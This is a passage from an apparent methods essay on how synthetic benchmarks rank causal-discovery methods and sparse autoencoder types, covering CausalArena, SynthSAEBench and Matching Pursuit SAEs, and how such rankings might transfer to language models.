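DCM was the best method on linear equations and the worst on neural-network equations. The other three methods kept their order, so DCM's drop accounts for all of the disagreement between the two rankings, which have a rank correlation of −0.2. Larger graphs did not change the order, and cutting the data to 50 samples only swapped VACA and NCM. The form of the equations therefore affected the ranking most in this experiment. The linear ranking is uncertain, though, because VACA crashed on 53% of the linear problems, and NCM and CausalNF were practically tied.

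A benchmark can favour some methods even if it draws many generators. Panayiotou and colleagues prove that, for a class of discrete models, the program can produce every dataset in the chosen space. But some kinds are much more likely than others. Linear models, for example, seldom appear unless the user asks for them, so an overall average favours methods that suit the common kinds. Separate results for each space are therefore more useful.

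Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built the causal models in *CausalArena* in different ways. The benchmark has 1,000 conventional synthetic models, 100 models of everyday processes and 100 built around scientific equations. One of the everyday models traces how wildfire smoke, official alerts and air filters affect a household's respiratory symptoms. They ran 18 methods on these models and emphasise how much the rankings shift.

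Their published averages suggest that the size of the shift depends on the score. Without interventions, the rank correlation between the conventional and the equation-based models works out at 0.62 for F1 on the arrows but only 0.28 for the number of wrong arrows. The second figure is low mainly because CauScale fell from second place to 17th and CDIS rose from 17th to second. Without those two methods, it would be 0.64. Graph size may explain part of this, because the conventional models have up to 100 variables and the equation-based ones at most 25. A method that makes many errors on a few large graphs has a poor average even if it does well on small ones.

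The top of the F1 ranking was more stable than the emphasis on shifting ranks suggests. FoundCause came first in all three families, and TabCausal, GIES and CDFM took the next three places in each. However, three of these four methods are neural networks pretrained on large collections of causal models. Li and colleagues warn that such methods may do well partly because the test models resemble their training data. If so, their lead across the three synthetic families might not carry over to real data.

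### Which SAE leads on SynthSAEBench?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five types of SAE on SynthSAEBench, at L0 values from 15 to 45 with five seeds each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed best but had poor MCC and F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs were in between on all three measures. The variation between seeds was usually too small to see on their plots, unlike the noise in SAEBench.

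They then varied one property of the generator at a time: the number of dimensions, the strength and pattern of the correlations, how often features fire, and how much feature strengths vary. They also tried a deeper hierarchy, with six levels below each root and two children per parent. They report the same overall pattern throughout, with Matryoshka SAEs ahead on feature quality and Matching Pursuit ahead on reconstruction.

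The exception was that standard SAEs with an L1 penalty had the best MCC of all five types when the standard deviation of a feature's strength was high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why. The top of their range is extreme, because the standard deviation goes up to 10 while features have an average strength of 4 to 5. The generator replaces negative strengths with zero, so at that setting about a third of the features chosen to fire would add nothing to the activation. Still, the result shows that the best method on one score can change while the overall pattern seems to hold.

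Changing the score affected the ranking more than changing the generator did. In every setting tested, Matching Pursuit ranked first among the SAEs by explained variance but not by F1. Only explained variance is available for a language model.

### How Matching Pursuit profits from overlap

An ordinary SAE encoder compares all its latents with the original activation at once. A Matching Pursuit SAE chooses them one at a time. It picks the latent $w$ that best fits what is left of the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder $r$:

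$$r_{t+1} = r_t - (w^\top r_t)\, w$$

If $w$ has a cosine of $c$ with the remainder, the step removes a share $c^2$ of the remainder's squared length, even if the latent doesn't correspond to a feature that is present. As with the chance level for feature recovery, one of 4,096 latents will be partly aligned with any remainder by luck. Its cosine is about 0.13 in 768 dimensions and 0.22 in 256, so a single step removes about 1.7% or 5% of the squared length. The lucky match is closer in 256 dimensions because directions are more crowded there, which also makes features overlap more.

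An ordinary encoder can't use these matches as easily. If one of its latents overlaps slightly with an active feature, that latent responds to the feature even when another latent already represents it. Matching Pursuit subtracts the represented feature before choosing the next latent, so each later choice can reduce the remaining error.

This fits what Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw when they varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256 and kept the number of features constant. With fewer dimensions, the other four SAE types explained less of the variance, as expected when features interfere more. Matching Pursuit explained more, while its MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that it overfits the overlap between features. A more direct test would fix the Matching Pursuit SAE's latents at 4,096 planted directions and compare its reconstruction error with that of a fully trained version.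 A lower error after training would show that the SAE reconstructs better by moving away from the true features.

### A simpler generator with another winner

In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment on independent features, TopK recovered by far the most features and Matryoshka SAEs did poorly. This seems to contradict the ranking here, but the two experiments differ in too many ways for a clean comparison.

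| | SynthSAEBench | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted features and dimensions | 16,384 in 768 | 3,200 in 100 |
| Latents | 4,096, a quarter of the features | 3,200, one per feature |
| Relations between features | Hierarchy and weak correlations | None |
| L0 of the SAEs | 15 to 45 | 20 |
| Main measure of recovery | MCC and F1 | Share of features recovered |
| Types in only one experiment | L1 and Matching Pursuit | TopK |

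The last row matters most because the conflict between the experiments is mainly about plain TopK, which the main SynthSAEBench comparison doesn't include. That comparison therefore can't show whether Matryoshka SAEs would have beaten plain TopK. The experiments share only BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, and on the simpler generator with unequal frequencies these three recovered between 7% and 9% of the features, too close to rank them.

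Korznikov and colleagues did also run TopK on SynthSAEBench, where it again came first, but by mean max cosine similarity. Scores of that kind aren't comparable with MCC when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features. In the earlier example, where 4,096 latents exactly match a quarter of the planted features, the MCC is 1. If the other features match their nearest latent only by chance, at about 0.13, an average over all the planted features is

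$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times 0.13 \approx 0.35$$

Training settings differ too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their Matryoshka SAEs an adapted auxiliary loss, which reduced the number of dead latents and improved the results, especially at low L0. Matryoshka SAEs without this loss would rank lower on the same data. To settle the question, someone would have to train all six types on both generators with the same tuning effort and report both scores.

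### From synthetic rankings to language models

The evidence that SynthSAEBench's ranking holds on language models is qualitative, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give no rank correlation. Besides the shared patterns described earlier, they point out that Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well on language models too but score poorly on SAEBench. The agreement is encouraging because it concerns very different types of SAE, which SAEBench tells apart better than similar ones. It doesn't show that SynthSAEBench could predict which of two similar designs would work better on a language model, which is how its builders hope people will use it.

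The argument also risks being circular. The case for SynthSAEBench's realism relies partly on its agreement with SAEBench, while Chanin's audit evaluates SAEBench partly by its agreement with SynthSAEBench. If the two benchmarks shared a bias, they could agree and both be wrong about which SAE finds a model's features. The audit's tests of noise and of training don't depend on SynthSAEBench, so its criticism of SAEBench doesn't rest only on comparing the two benchmarks.

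In at least one case, the ranking changed between an artificial network and a language model. In the circuit benchmark MIB, the version of edge attribution patching that did better on GPT-2 did slightly worse on a network trained to contain a known circuit. The two comparisons used different scores, so the change of network may not be the only cause. In image research, choosing settings on rendered images helped on photographs of the same scene, but not reliably.

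For SAEs, a proper comparison would use many configurations, because even a perfect match between two rankings of five types has a 1 in 120 chance of being luck. A researcher could train the 35 SAEs of Chanin's audit on SynthSAEBench and a matching set on a language model. They could then rank the first set by F1 and the second by sparse probing on the 113 datasets, and calculate the rank correlation across types and within each type. The L0 values would need care, since 25 active latents may be right for SynthSAEBench and far too few for Gemma. Training each configuration with several seeds would show how much agreement the noise allows, because two rankings that each change with the seed can't agree closely with one another.
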